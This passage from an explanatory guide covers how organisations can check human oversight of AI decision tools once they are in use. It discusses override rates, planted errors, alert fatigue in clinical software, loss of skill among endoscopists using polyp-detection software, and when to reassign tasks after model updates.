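Most experiments are also too short for people to learn how to use a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that the typical experiment in the 2024 review had a single session with no practice, a median of 30 cases and no feedback on whether answers were right. Employees may use a model for years, and could learn where it tends to fail or get tired of using it. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI tools because they found it too burdensome to reconcile the output with their own judgement.

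The people and the stakes differ too. An online worker who misjudges an invented patient might lose a few cents, while a doctor could harm someone and face a lawsuit. Those risks could make the doctor check the model more carefully, or follow it because that seems easier to defend, so researchers can't simply adjust a laboratory result up or down for the workplace.

After a trial on old cases, an organisation can run a second one during normal work. The Polish endoscopy centres described below used the date of each examination to decide whether it would have AI assistance. The same approach would work for invoices, as long as the mix of invoices was similar on days with and without the model.

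### Signs of failure in use

Once the system is in use, the organisation rarely knows straight away which decisions were right. It has to watch for indirect signs, each of which can have a harmless or a serious cause.

| Sign | Harmless cause | Serious cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate near zero | The model is almost always right | Staff have stopped checking | Have a second person judge a random sample without the model |
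| Shrinking review time | Staff have become quicker | Staff are skimming | Compare errors in fast and slow reviews of similar cases |
| Missed planted errors | The planted errors are unrealistic | Overreliance | Use mistakes that the model has really made |
| Dismissed alerts | The alerts are irrelevant | Staff overlook important alerts | Review a sample of dismissed alerts |
| Declining unaided skill | The cases have become harder | Staff have lost practice | Test staff on a fixed set of old cases |

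The pilot results help to interpret the override rate. Suppose staff and the model disagreed on a third of cases when they answered separately in the pilot, but staff now override the model in only 1% of cases. Staff are then either deferring to the model almost every time they disagree or no longer forming their own view. That may be fine if the model is much better than they are, but then the organisation is paying for reviews that change almost nothing.

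Planted errors test vigilance most directly, because the organisation knows the right answer. It needs a safeguard that removes any missed errors before they affect a payment or a patient's treatment. If staff miss 4 of 20 planted errors in a month, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so a manager should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

### Alert fatigue

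Hospital and clinic software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to such messages after receiving too many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

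For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If this link is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. For example, a clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate falls to 14%, and the clinician acts on 0.56. However, clinicians who receive more reminders may accept fewer because they have sicker patients and less time for each message. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many conditions patients had, but this may not fully account for those differences.

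Acceptance also fell with repetition, dropping 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests that cutting repeated alerts would help more than redesigning old ones to look new.

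More specific alerts can keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on warnings about painkillers that a patient's genes make riskier. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the warnings each year from 2020 to 2024. The rate varied by department, from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. Specialists may have had better reasons to overrule the warnings, so a low acceptance rate isn't necessarily a bad sign.

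Low acceptance can be a reasonable response to a poor model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. But the model missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms, so training staff to respond more often wouldn't have solved the main problem.

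Interviews help to distinguish these causes. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some didn't notice alerts at all, and others recognised them from a title or colour and dismissed them without reading further. But some quickly dismissed alerts were still useful, because a glance prompted a second thought. A log would record all of these as overrides. Asking for a reason each time would add another click, so an organisation may learn more by interviewing staff about a sample of recent dismissals.

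Many hospitals let staff mute a sepsis alert for a period to reduce alert fatigue. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this and found that the model then did little better than chance at telling apart patients who would and wouldn't develop sepsis, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alarm, and muting it also silenced the later alerts that mattered. An organisation should therefore test its remedy for alert fatigue as carefully as it tested the model.

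### Loss of skill

People who always work with a model may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres that began to use polyp-detection software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of their colonoscopies in the three months before they had the software, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after it was introduced, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

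The study compared two periods and didn't assign endoscopists to work with or without the software, so something else could have caused the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the extra work may have made endoscopists less thorough. Zhou adds that the researchers didn't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The share of male patients also rose, but this is a less likely explanation because men have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up.

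A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
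|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists did better while they had the software. After accounting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance from before the software was introduced to after it was removed. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For experienced endoscopists, the interval around the final result is about 23% to 31%, so a fall of five points is still possible. By the formula above, detecting a five-point rise from 30% takes about 1,370 examinations in each phase, even before allowing for differences between endoscopists. The experienced group had fewer than 1,100 per phase and the inexperienced group fewer than 700.

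The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish endoscopists worked with the software on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. Someone used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively on a day without them, but recover after a few weeks without them. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved over less of the colonoscopy video when the software was on. A hospital that finds a drop in unaided performance should test its staff again after a longer break from the software before concluding that they have lost the skill.

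*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* recommends regular checks in which clinicians work without AI, with results adjusted for case difficulty. Checks on live patients are slow. Detecting a fall like the one in Poland takes about 820 unaided examinations in each period, so one endoscopist's decline could go unnoticed for years. Testing clinicians on a fixed set of recorded cases with known answers is faster and puts no patient at risk, but it measures only how well they interpret a recording, not how well they handle the instrument.

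The organisation can have clerks code some invoices without the model to learn whether the department could manage if the model failed. Knowing this is worth a few extra errors. If the model raises accuracy from 80% to 83%, and clerks code one invoice in twenty without it, they make only 1.5 more errors per 1,000 invoices.

### When to reassign the task

A better model is the most obvious reason to reconsider who does what. The organisation should keep its trial cases and run each new version on them, which requires no staff time. If the new version outperforms the staff, the organisation should ask whether they still add anything, rather than whether the model helps them.

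A higher score can also hide new mistakes. Suppose a new version raises accuracy on 1,000 cases from 80% to 88% by fixing 120 errors and making 40 new ones. Staff may have learned to check the kinds of case the old version got wrong, but the 40 new errors are in cases where they had good reason to trust the system. Staff should see examples of the new errors before the new version goes live, and the errors planted in the following weeks should include similar ones.

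New staff are another reason to repeat the test, because a model may not help them in the way it helped their predecessors. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the detection rate rose from 47.3% to 59.9% among experts who used the software but did not improve significantly among non-experts. The Norwegian trial found the opposite, although both trials used the same company's product and separated the groups at 1,000 colonoscopies. The trials counted different growths and included different patients, and some of the subgroup results may be due to chance. Even so, a hospital can't predict from staff experience alone who will benefit. Trainees also need enough unaided cases to learn the skill.

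The caseload can change even when the model stays the same. A firm might buy a foreign subsidiary whose invoices look very different from those in the pilot, or a hospital might replace its scanners. Early warnings include a jump in low-confidence cases or in disagreements between staff and the model. When one appears, people should take back only the affected cases until a fresh sample shows how accurate the model is on them. If changing prices or wages alter the cost of errors or staff time, the organisation only has to recalculate its deferral rule, because the accuracy figures still hold.
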